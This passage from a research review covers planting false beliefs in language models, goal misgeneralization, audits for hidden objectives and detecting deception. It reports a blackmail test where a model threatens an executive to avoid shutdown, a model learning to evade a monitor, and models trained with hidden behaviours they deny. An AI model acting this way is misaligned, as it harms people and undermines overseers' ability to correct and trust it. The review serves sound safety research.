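Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how closely a planted fact behaves like knowledge from the model's original training. They measure it by generality, robustness and internal representation. These measures overlap with Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief.

Generality means that the planted fact affects tasks that don't mention it. To test the belief about cakes, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fit the planted fact or the real one. Prompted and SDF models usually relied on the planted fact, though egregious facts influenced practical tasks less. Edited models mostly didn't use the planted facts.

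Variety in the documents mattered for these results. When the researchers replaced the documents with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on distant tasks. A model can learn to repeat a claim without connecting it to much else, and direct questions alone wouldn't reveal this.

SDF models held to planted facts more firmly than prompted models in robustness tests. In one test, the researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. Asked about the vote in Kansas, the SDF model still said the amendment had passed, while the prompted and edited models correctly said it had failed. In other tests, models had to find errors in text that asserted the planted fact, or defend the fact over four turns against a model that argued it was false. SDF models kept to most of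 the planted facts in these tests, while prompted models often abandoned them.

The instruction to use common sense is a slightly unfair test of prompting because it conflicts with another part of the same prompt, so a prompted model that drops the fact may only be following the newer instruction. The debates are better evidence because the opponent gave arguments instead of instructions.

Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to believe six false claims, then had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. Longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the planted beliefs, and the model switched between the false and true versions partway through in at most 10% of responses. One response mentioned that 350°F was common advice for baking cakes but still settled on the planted 450°F.

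False beliefs that contradict basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. This is a good example of what Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing.

A web search that returned the true account also weakened SDF beliefs considerably. But a search that returned the false account was similarly persuasive to a model with no planted belief, so these models seem to defer to search results whatever they believed before. A sincere believer should also give up a belief when a reliable source contradicts it, so a belief doesn't have to withstand all contrary evidence to be sincere.

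### What the truth probes found

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on 200 simple statements about what category something belongs to, such as whether a named airline is a company. They then applied it to pairs of answers about each planted fact, one true and one false. They counted the planted fact as believed only when the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. A probe that labeled each answer independently at random would meet this criterion a quarter of the time.

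Both prompting and SDF passed this test on most facts, though not the most egregious ones. For prompted models, the probe therefore disagreed with the robustness tests. This may be because the probe partly detects whether an answer fits the text before it, which for a prompted model includes the false claim. When the researchers added the warning about false training, the probe's support for the planted facts fell more for prompted models than for SDF models. The probe's results without the warning did not show that the prompted models' belief would be so easy to dislodge.

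The researchers also trained "adversarial" probes to look for a direction in the activations that separated planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 more topics about which they planted nothing. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the planted facts were true, a probe couldn't do well just by recognizing material from synthetic documents.

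The table summarizes the results for SDF.

| Kind of planted fact | Behavior | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | Often uses the fact, but may reject it when challenged | Mixed | Classifies it as false |
| Subtle technical error | Uses and usually defends the fact | Usually classifies it as true | Classifies it as false |
| Event before the cutoff | Uses and usually defends the fact | Usually classifies it as true | Misses 3 of 5 falsehoods |
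| Event after the cutoff | Uses and usually defends the fact | Usually classifies it as true | Misses every falsehood |

The model's behavior and the adversarial probe broadly agree on egregiously false claims, which the model can reject and the probe can detect. They disagree on subtle errors. For example, a model may act as if Roman concrete absorbs methane even though its activations for that claim differ from those for real knowledge.

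The model might do this because it retains the truth without using it, like the agent that never consults its accurate map. But the probe may also have found a difference unrelated to belief. Slocum and colleagues examined an adversarial probe's direction and found that it drew on features for false statements and conspiracy theories, as expected, but also on features for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal rather than surprising. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the features for normality may reflect how the documents presented the false facts. The features for hypothetical scenarios are harder to dismiss, because they suggest that the model represents some planted facts a bit like fiction.

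The probes' failure on events after the cutoff is weak evidence of deep belief, because the model never knew the truth and there is little reason to expect its activations to mark the claim as false. The best evidence that SDF can replace a known truth therefore comes from only three pre-cutoff events that the probes missed. The table also compares results from two different models. The behavioral tests used the 70B model with one planted fact at a time, while the adversarial probes used the 8B model with 40.

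### Training a model to believe its prompt

SDF requires new training for every fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed between two markers in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact between the markers before each document. The main version used about 1,000 facts with roughly 500 documents each. They also included some true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the markers as a sign of falsehood, and ordinary conversations in which the marked fact was missing or irrelevant.

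They then tested the model on facts it hadn't trained on. Their "belief rate" is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning, in the answer or the written reasoning, that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. This measure excludes responses that act on a fact and cite the prompt, although people often believe things and remember where they read them. In a related test, the original model acted on 30% of the false facts but did so without citing the prompt only 8% of the time.

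The trained model came close to SDF models that had each trained on the fact in question, both on questions about consequences and on rough estimates, except for events after the cutoff. It was less resistant to challenges than the SDF models, but after a user had twice objected that reliable sources contradicted the fact, it still asserted the fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

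To examine the model's internals, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how activations at a middle layer would affect the model's final output. It converts them into a score for every token:

scores = U · norm(J h)

Here h is the list of activations, J is a matrix fitted in advance to approximate the effect of the later layers, and norm and U are the model's own final steps for turning activations into token scores. The researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese, and averaged the count over the middle layers.

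Just after the original model read a false fact, the count was 0.534, compared with 0.007 after a true one. For the trained model, the counts were 0.013 and 0.010, so the lens showed almost no difference. For an SDF model, the count was 0.006 for the fact it had trained on and 0.324 for false facts planted in other models.

These results don't change the earlier conclusion about ordinary prompting. The original model seldom used a false fact as its own knowledge, almost never defended it, and showed internal signs of treating it as false. Slocum and colleagues got a different result for prompted models with their standard probe, but they used a larger model, more persuasive prompts and a different readout. Sutradhar and Roger found that a prompt can give a model something more like a belief if the model has been trained to treat part of the prompt as knowledge.

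Whether this works in larger models is less clear. After similar training, Qwen3.6-27B acted on the fact about 90% of the time, but it acted on the fact without citing the prompt no more than 20% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that its apparent belief was mostly tag-following, meaning it went along with whatever was between the markers.

The lens results could also mean that training suppressed the signal for falsehood instead of producing belief. When the researchers put ordinary false statements in the prompt without the markers, the count was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones. Refitting the lens to each trained model didn't change the findings, so an outdated lens doesn't explain them. But the count didn't predict which facts the trained model would defend, with a correlation of 0.03 across 80 facts.

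Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for acting on the fact without naming its source. This raised the share of conversations in which it held its position from 47% to 55%, and the model was now less likely to stand by facts with higher falsity counts after objections (a correlation of −0.37). But the reward also covered the written reasoning, so the model may have learned to hide where the fact came from without believing it more. The researchers acknowledge that training on a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust.

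### Roles, fictions and beliefs formed during a task

A model could pass many of these tests by pretending to believe the planted fact. For comparison, Slocum and colleagues told a model without planted beliefs to pretend that a false fact was true. It did well on direct questions but often dropped the fact when told to scrutinize its reasoning. It was also much less likely than SDF models to act on subtle falsehoods and false versions of past events when doing so would cause real harm. SDF models therefore aren't just pretending in the way that a model does on request, though a model that kept pretending despite the harm would also pass this test.

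Even when each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, training on the documents planted all but the egregious facts about as well as before. But when the researchers trained the model on conversations in which it had instructions to pretend, it stopped acting on the facts once those instructions were removed. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays roles rather than what it takes to be true. If so, a model that treats its training as role-play could keep its original beliefs.

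SDF can also change more than the belief researchers want to study. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented minerals, rivers and companies. The original model gave the invented things a 0.8% chance of being real, on average. Models that had each learned one false fact through SDF gave them an average of 34.3%, while their confidence in real things barely changed. If such a model then behaves differently, the cause might be a general tendency to accept made-up things as real rather than the planted fact.

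An SDF belief is stored in the weights after training on millions of tokens, but the beliefs that matter most in an agent often come from what it observes while running. For example, an agent may conclude from one board that the square to its right is open, and may need to revise that belief a step later. A probe that works on one kind of belief may not work on the other. The model that believes its prompt is a closer comparison because it also receives the fact while running, but it was trained to accept marked facts without question, whereas an agent has to judge what its observations mean.

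The planted facts in both studies were also mostly about the world, and it may be harder to plant a belief about the model's own situation. Sutradhar and Roger tried this with a test in which an email assistant can blackmail an executive who is about to shut it down. With no added fact, the trained 27B model blackmailed the executive in 13 of 120 runs. When they added a marked fact that the company's mail system was real, it did so in 8 of 120, which isn't a clear change. The model had rarely described the scenario as a test without the fact, so there was little suspicion for the fact to remove. The researchers measured only behavior in this test, so they can't tell whether the model disbelieved the fact or believed it and acted the same way.

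## Telling a misunderstood goal from a false belief

An agent that does the wrong thing may have learned the wrong goal, or it may have the right goal and a false belief about how to reach it. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents usually ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

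The agents may have learned to go right, or they may have wanted the coin and expected to find it at the right end. Both kinds of agent would make the same moves on the training levels. As in the coffee and tea example, seeing more of the same behavior wouldn't help an observer tell which explanation is correct.

### Levels that separate the explanations

Moving the coin helps, but the agent's score on the new levels can be misleading. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, got the coin 59.13% of the time, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it 55.50% of the time, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin. Watching what an agent does when it can see the coin is more informative. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it. If it had wanted the coin and merely expected it elsewhere,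 seeing it should have corrected the mistake.

However, the agent might not have recognized the coin when it was away from the wall. An agent that could detect walls but not coins would have done just as well in training.

Langosco and colleagues also built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. An agent that wanted to be at the wall, or that expected the coin there, should have stopped or turned back. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. An unchangeable belief that the coin is always farther to the right would produce the same moves as a desire to go right, so no level could distinguish them, but "it goes right" is the simpler description. These agents also had no memory and chose each move from the current image alone, so they couldn't have formed an expectation during a level and revised it later.

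The fix is the same under both explanations: vary the coin's position in training. Placing it randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level produced an agent that could find them anywhere. These results show how to prevent the failure, but not what the original agent wanted, because the new training produced a different agent.

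A false expectation is a more plausible explanation in another of Langosco and colleagues' games, where agents collected keys and got a reward for each chest they opened. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and twice as many keys as chests in the test. The agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, as an agent might if it wanted to open chests and expected keys to be scarce. But occasionally an agent left a chest unopened and spent the rest of a run trying to reach the corner of the screen where the game displayed pictures of the keys it already held. Expecting a shortage of keys can't explain that behavior. The keys themselves seem to have attracted the agent, as the useless key may have attracted Arghal and colleagues' agent.

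CoinRun also shows that reading goals from internals can mislead. The agents' networks included a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic guides training but doesn't choose moves. Its estimates were highest at the end of the level and didn't clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. An investigator who took these estimates as the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted, all 114 times, that the agent would stay at the wall.

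### What the maze network tracked

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents, for which the cheese in training was always within a 5-by-5 area in the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. Straight-line distance helped predict the outcome even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby attracts the agent and that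 it isn't only weighing the length of the route.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these 11 with ones from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the splitting point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The researchers could often redirect the agent toward a chosen spot by raising just one of the 32,768 activations, at the position in the channel that corresponded to that spot.

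Mini and colleagues describe these channels as representing a goal. They represent a belief at least as much, because the edit works by giving the network a false location for the cheese. The agent's response to the edit reveals its goal, since a network that avoided cheese could have the same channels but would move away from the false location. The experiment therefore shows that the agent records where the cheese is, uses that record, and tends to approach the recorded location. The channels marked the cheese in various parts of the maze, so when the agent went to the corner instead, it had probably not overlooked the cheese.

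The experiment doesn't establish that cheese is the agent's main goal. The agent didn't always go to the edited location, just as it didn't always go to real cheese, and the edits worked less well far from the route to the corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also carry information about the cheese.

Much less is known about the corner. The researchers found that adding a particular vector to the activations made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. They didn't identify channels that represent the corner as a destination. The agent might value the corner itself, or might treat it as a likely place for cheese when no cheese is close enough to attract it.

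### Scores for goal-directedness

To compare many agents or many possible goals, researchers need a measure. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing. For a single decision with n options, the score is

max over β of E[log π_β(a | s)] − log(1/n)

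Here π_β chooses action a in situation s with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), as in inverse planning, and E averages over what the agent does. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. With the best β, π_β also gives that move a probability of 80%, so the average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gives log(1/2) = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum.

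A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that adding a sign to the score would fix this. A harder problem is that a mouse that wants the cheese but can't tell where it is would score 0, the same as a mouse that doesn't care. The score also can't distinguish "get the coin" from "go right" on CoinRun's training levels, where both goals predict the same moves. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should keep predicting an agent's behavior when the agent's situation changes, while a spurious one should stop predicting it.

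Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, allow for limited ability by comparing an agent with the best that an agent of the same ability could do:

GD = (R_agent − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

Each R is an average result. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm, the agent's towers average 16 cm, and an agent that could measure blocks equally well and made full use of that ability would average 17 cm. Then GD is 0.5, regardless of how tall a tower a perfect builder could make.

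To estimate each model's ability, the researchers first asked it only to work out the height of a block. The model could measure the block as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10% each time. The researchers then used the errors in the final estimates to simulate how tall each model's tower should have been. Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, built shorter towers than the simulations predicted. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

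This result suggests that the models didn't fail from lack of skill, provided they tried their best on the smaller task. It doesn't show whether a model cared too little about the tower's height or wrongly believed that one measurement was enough. The method also tests only the goal given in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short, a goal that would compete with measuring carefully.

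Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective, partly because goals can be described in more or less detail. The CoinRun agent might have wanted a coin, or a coin next to a wall at the right end of a level. With the second goal, it would run past a coin in the middle without having any false belief. A similar ambiguity arose when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, but its training had rewarded yellow things and lines equally.

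It is always possible to add another condition to the description of an agent's goal, so there may be no single correct description. But developers usually need to know only which of a few descriptions predicts what the agent will do in cases that matter to them. The test with the gem provided this kind of information.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals inside networks, since different networks can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained probes to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is little evidence against finding goals in a single agent, where researchers can hold the network fixed and move the cheese. The tasks also only involved sorting points into two groups, so the networks weren't pursuing anything in an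 environment.

A better objection is that a mouse searching for cheese might represent the cheese only as "something yellow". The maze network's channels could have the same limitation, and testing for it would require a maze with yellow objects other than cheese.

### Audits for hidden objectives

The researchers in these games had a short list of goals to test, but investigators of a language model may not. To test whether investigators can identify a goal without such a list, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and ask others to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit the way its training rewarded answers.

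Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained every version not to confess. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Successful audits |
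|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a second model that wrote varied openings for the audited model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a second model that wrote varied texts for it to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |

How much the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. They helped most with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. They made little difference for models that had learned from example conversations and received the same weaker training. After stronger training against confession, the tools lowered success by about 4 percentage points on average.

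In some cases the tools found the right evidence but the investigator failed to use it. One model secretly wrote code that worked only on the specific cases in a test. An internal tool pointed to the format of programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about code. A more capable investigator might have used this clue better. For a model that was skeptical of AI regulation, a tool that describes activations in words raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 16 to 14 of 16. Two of the tools that used a second model to write prompts each succeeded in 15 of 16.

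Audits without access to internals work best when a model's outputs reveal what the auditors are looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of models with planted biases about race, gender or age. Auditors without internal tools tended to succeed more often when a model mentioned its bias more often in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79). In *Pando* (2026), prompting did at least as well as every internal method when models explained themselves faithfully. By contrast, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested five fixed prompting techniques on models that secretly served someone's interests in certain circumstances. The techniques never detected the loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom the model served, even when the auditors knew what triggered it.

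Finding a hidden behavior is also easier than finding the goal behind it. Several of the behaviors in *AuditBench*, such as flattering users, could come from different goals or beliefs. A model might flatter people because it wants their approval or because it believes praise helps them. An audit that finds flattery gives developers something to investigate, but they would still have to vary the situation to find out why the model does it.

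### Decoding what an agent takes its task to be

An agent that skips a step in a task may have misread its instructions, or it may believe it has already done that step. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to imitate each mistake inside Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The model wrote code for a list of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether any of several words were palindromes. The researchers found 122 attention heads whose combined output encoded the next task. They inserted that output into a separate run of the same model and asked it what operation was being performed. Its answer matched the next task more than 90% of the time, even three tokens before the model began writing the relevant code.

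To change what the model took its instructions to be, they made a larger set of 250 heads read the task list from a different prompt, while keeping the completed code the same. The model then carried out the other prompt's next task about 94% of the time, even when the two prompts used different programming languages.

To change which tasks the model treated as finished, the researchers left the list alone and replaced the heads' queries, the signals that determine which information each head selects. They took the new queries from a run in which the next task was already complete. The model then skipped that task and did the one after it in about 57% of cases, compared with about 3% when they changed random heads. The first edit resembles a misunderstood instruction, while this one resembles a false belief about progress.

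These results come from prompts that spelled out every task. When the model had to infer a rule from examples, the decoded description was right only 36.2% of the time, averaged over 39 kinds of rule. The description also concerns what the model is about to do, so if an agent is about to do the wrong thing, researchers would need a separate readout of what it thinks the user asked for to tell whether it misunderstood the request or is disregarding it.

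### An order for the tests

The agent in the earlier example was told to "reach the exit" but heads for the wrong square. If it isn't trying to hide its goal, developers can narrow down the cause with the following tests, starting with those that need no access to its internals.

1. Test the skills the task requires, for example by having the agent travel to other marked squares on the same board. If it can't, its failure to reach the exit is poor evidence about its goal.
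2. In separate runs, ask the agent where the exit is and what its instructions require. A wrong answer suggests which mistake to look for. Right answers are weaker evidence, because the agent may have worked them out only when asked.
3. State the exit's location in the prompt, without suggesting a move, and run the agent again. If it now goes to the exit, it probably had a false belief about the location. If it doesn't, such a belief is an unlikely explanation, unless the agent disregarded the correction.
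4. Remove that statement and clarify the instruction instead. An improvement suggests that the agent had misunderstood the request. Developers who make both changes at once won't know which one helped.
5. If neither change helps, separate the features of the square the agent prefers. Move any object on it, change its color, and put the exit on the other side of the board. Whatever the agent continues to follow is the best candidate for its goal, and each feature it stops following is one to discard.
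6. With access to activations, edit the agent's record of where that candidate is, and separately its record of where the exit is. If only the first edit redirects the agent, it is probably pursuing the candidate and not the exit. Before relying on an edit that has no effect, check that the same edit can redirect the agent on boards where it does go to the exit.

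## Detecting deception

A false statement is deceptive only if the speaker doesn't believe it and intends the hearer to believe it. To detect deception, an observer therefore has to find out what the agent believes without relying on what it says.

### A definition with a behavioral test for belief

Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, define deception entirely in terms of behavior. As restated by Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the definition is that an agent S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

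- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T believes φ, and φ is false, and
- S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, and it would therefore be willing to switch policies if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Researchers can sometimes check these conditions by changing what an AI agent observes and running it again.

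Sahbane and colleagues give the example of a war game in which one player, the signaller, is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. The signaller knows its type and either defends or retreats. Its opponent sees only that choice and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points if it is not attacked, plus 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. A weak signaller that retreats reveals its weakness, is attacked and gets 1 point. If it defends, the opponent takes it to be strong and doesn't attack, so it gets 2. The signaller therefore always defends.

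This counts as deception when the signaller is weak. The opponent falsely believes that the signaller is strong, because it acts as it would if it had seen strength, and it would have attacked if it had seen weakness. The signaller intends to prevent an attack, because it would retreat when weak if it knew no attack was coming. The signaller also doesn't believe that it is strong.

But by the same test, the signaller doesn't believe that it is weak either. It sees its own type but defends whether it is weak or strong, so its behavior doesn't depend on what it saw. This isn't a problem here, because the definition requires only that the signaller not believe the false claim. It would be a problem if a weak signaller misread its type and sincerely believed it was strong. It would have defended anyway, so the test would still find no belief, and the honest mistake would count as deception under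 the definition. A probe for the type it registered might distinguish this mistake from deception, as might another choice that depends on its type, such as whether to call for reinforcements.

### The labeling problem

To show that a deception detector works, researchers have to test it on examples they know to be deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have the right examples. The examples have to contain strategic deception, because that is where detectors are most needed. Ordinary testing can reveal problems such as flattery, and further training can reduce them, but a model that strategically deceives its developers may behave well whenever they test it. To label an example, researchers must know what the model believed and what it wanted someone else to believe. They usually infer this from the design of the prompt or from what the model says in another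 context, and either inference can be wrong.

Behavior can mislead others without being strategic. A stick insect fools predators with its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines to go out, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. By contrast, a poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent will think. To investigate the dog's behavior, a researcher could check whether it changes its approach when its owner looks skeptical.

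Similar doubts arise about AI systems. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarized loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe disfavored applicants more critically. It may have planned to get around the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording without any plan. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, but it's impossible to tell from the summaries alone.

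A model may also be playing a part. One prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the documents were safe, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they were likely to encounter such prompts in real use. Larger and newer models generally answered that most types of MASK prompt were unlikely. The question itself could have influenced those answers, but Gemini also often guessed AI safety researcher when asked only what job a prompt's author probably had.

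A widely used test of insider trading has the same weakness. The model plays a trading bot called Alpha, which can trade on an illegal tip and then hide this from its boss. The boss is fictional, and the model may assume that the real user knows this and so is not being deceived.

Sometimes a model that seems to be lying is trying to follow awkward instructions. In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter, which looks like an attempt to trick the user, but then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. It seems to have been looking for a way to refuse within the required format, although a more capable model might have deceived the user by leaving out the explanation.

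Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect, so Gemini was probably doing more than following an instruction. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, it was sincere when it said so. A researcher who labeled that statement a lie because Gemini identifies itself correctly elsewhere would be training or testing a detector on a false label.

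*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a 2026 review, found that most studies of strategic deception explicitly prompted or strongly guided the model to deceive. None of the studies adequately distinguished strategic reasoning from patterns learned from chats.

### Ways around the labels

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find them all useful but insufficient. One is to look for statements that the model knows to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. This makes examples easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether false statements made while playing a role count.

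Researchers could also take labels from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But this method labels any deception the model doesn't write about as honest. A detector that only recognized written plans to deceive would then score perfectly, and the test wouldn't show whether it could also detect unwritten ones.

Researchers can try to get the missing label by training a model to hold a known belief and lie about it. They still have to check that the model adopted the belief, as with the planted facts about cakes and Roman concrete, and this is harder if they also train the model to hide it. The best beliefs to use are those that affect what the model does as well as what it says.

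Another option is to study agents doing realistic work, where their actions can contradict what they say. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this research, but suspicious actions in realistic tasks have more possible explanations, and current models may rarely deceive strategically in these tasks. The last option is to train a detector on simple lies and hope that it generalizes. It might also catch sophisticated lies, but no one can show that it does without examples of them.

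How much the labeling problem matters depends on what the detector is for. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes a weak hope from a strong one. Under the weak hope, a detector is one of several tools for finding bad behavior, and it can help even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying. Under the strong hope, it would support claims such as "there is at most a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal." The labeling problem is a much more serious obstacle to the strong hope, because a detector that finds misbehavior without identifying beliefs can't justify claims about them.

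### Comparing statements with and without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures lying by comparing a model's answers about the same fact in two settings. Each of its more than 1,500 examples includes a prompt that gives the model a reason to make a false statement, for instance in a press release. Neutral questions about the same fact elicit the model's belief. The model is inaccurate if its belief is false, and it lies if its statement under pressure differs from its belief. A model that sincerely repeats a popular myth is therefore inaccurate but honest.

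The researchers asked the model for each belief three times, and for yes-or-no facts they added two indirect questions. If the answers were inconsistent, they recorded that the model had no belief and didn't count its statement as a lie. The models they tested in early 2025 lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples.

Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest, with a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and the honesty score. The scoring method could explain part of this correlation, because it can't count a model's statements as lies if the model contradicts itself. Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often, so more of their statements could count as lies.

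To check the method, the researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated scoring 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its role, whether its earlier statement was true, and its answers matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. Neither check rules out role-play, because a model that was only playing a part would also acknowledge that its lines were false.

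MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it says without pressure, and assumes that the model still believes what it said without pressure. But *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that when the prompt supplies the facts, MASK takes the belief from the prompt instead of eliciting it from the model. The secret service example is one of these cases, so the accuracy of its label depends on whether the model believed that it was guarding documents.

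### Probes for deception

Probes might detect deception without questioning the model. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. According to *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which reproduced the method, the training data consisted of true statements that the model processed under instructions to be either honest or deceptive. The labels therefore recorded which instruction the model had received, so a probe could learn to recognize the instruction's effects without detecting a belief.

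To use the probe, researchers average its score over the tokens of a response and flag the response if the average passes a threshold. They set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at that rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code had calculated the threshold from individual token scores instead of response averages. Correcting this reduced the share of deceptive responses caught to 73.2%.

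Later tests used more varied lies. *Liars' Bench*, by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), covers models instructed to lie and models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that these probes and a detector based on follow-up questions performed near chance in many of the benchmark's settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that detectors often fail to carry over from one type of lie to another, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie, which is when access to a model's internals should help most.

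### Detectors on models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to improve the labels by training 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something and deny it when asked. Some versions acted on the belief that the user was a woman. Such a model used feminine forms for the speaker when translating a user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, but said it had no information when asked directly whether the user was male or female.

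The researchers kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested some of the models on new tasks where the belief was relevant but not mentioned. Qwen 3.5 models trained to assume a certain gender did so in 60% of these tasks, and Qwen 3.6 models did so in 78%. These answers contradict the models' denials, so they are better evidence of belief than the denials alone.

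The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Models prompted to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
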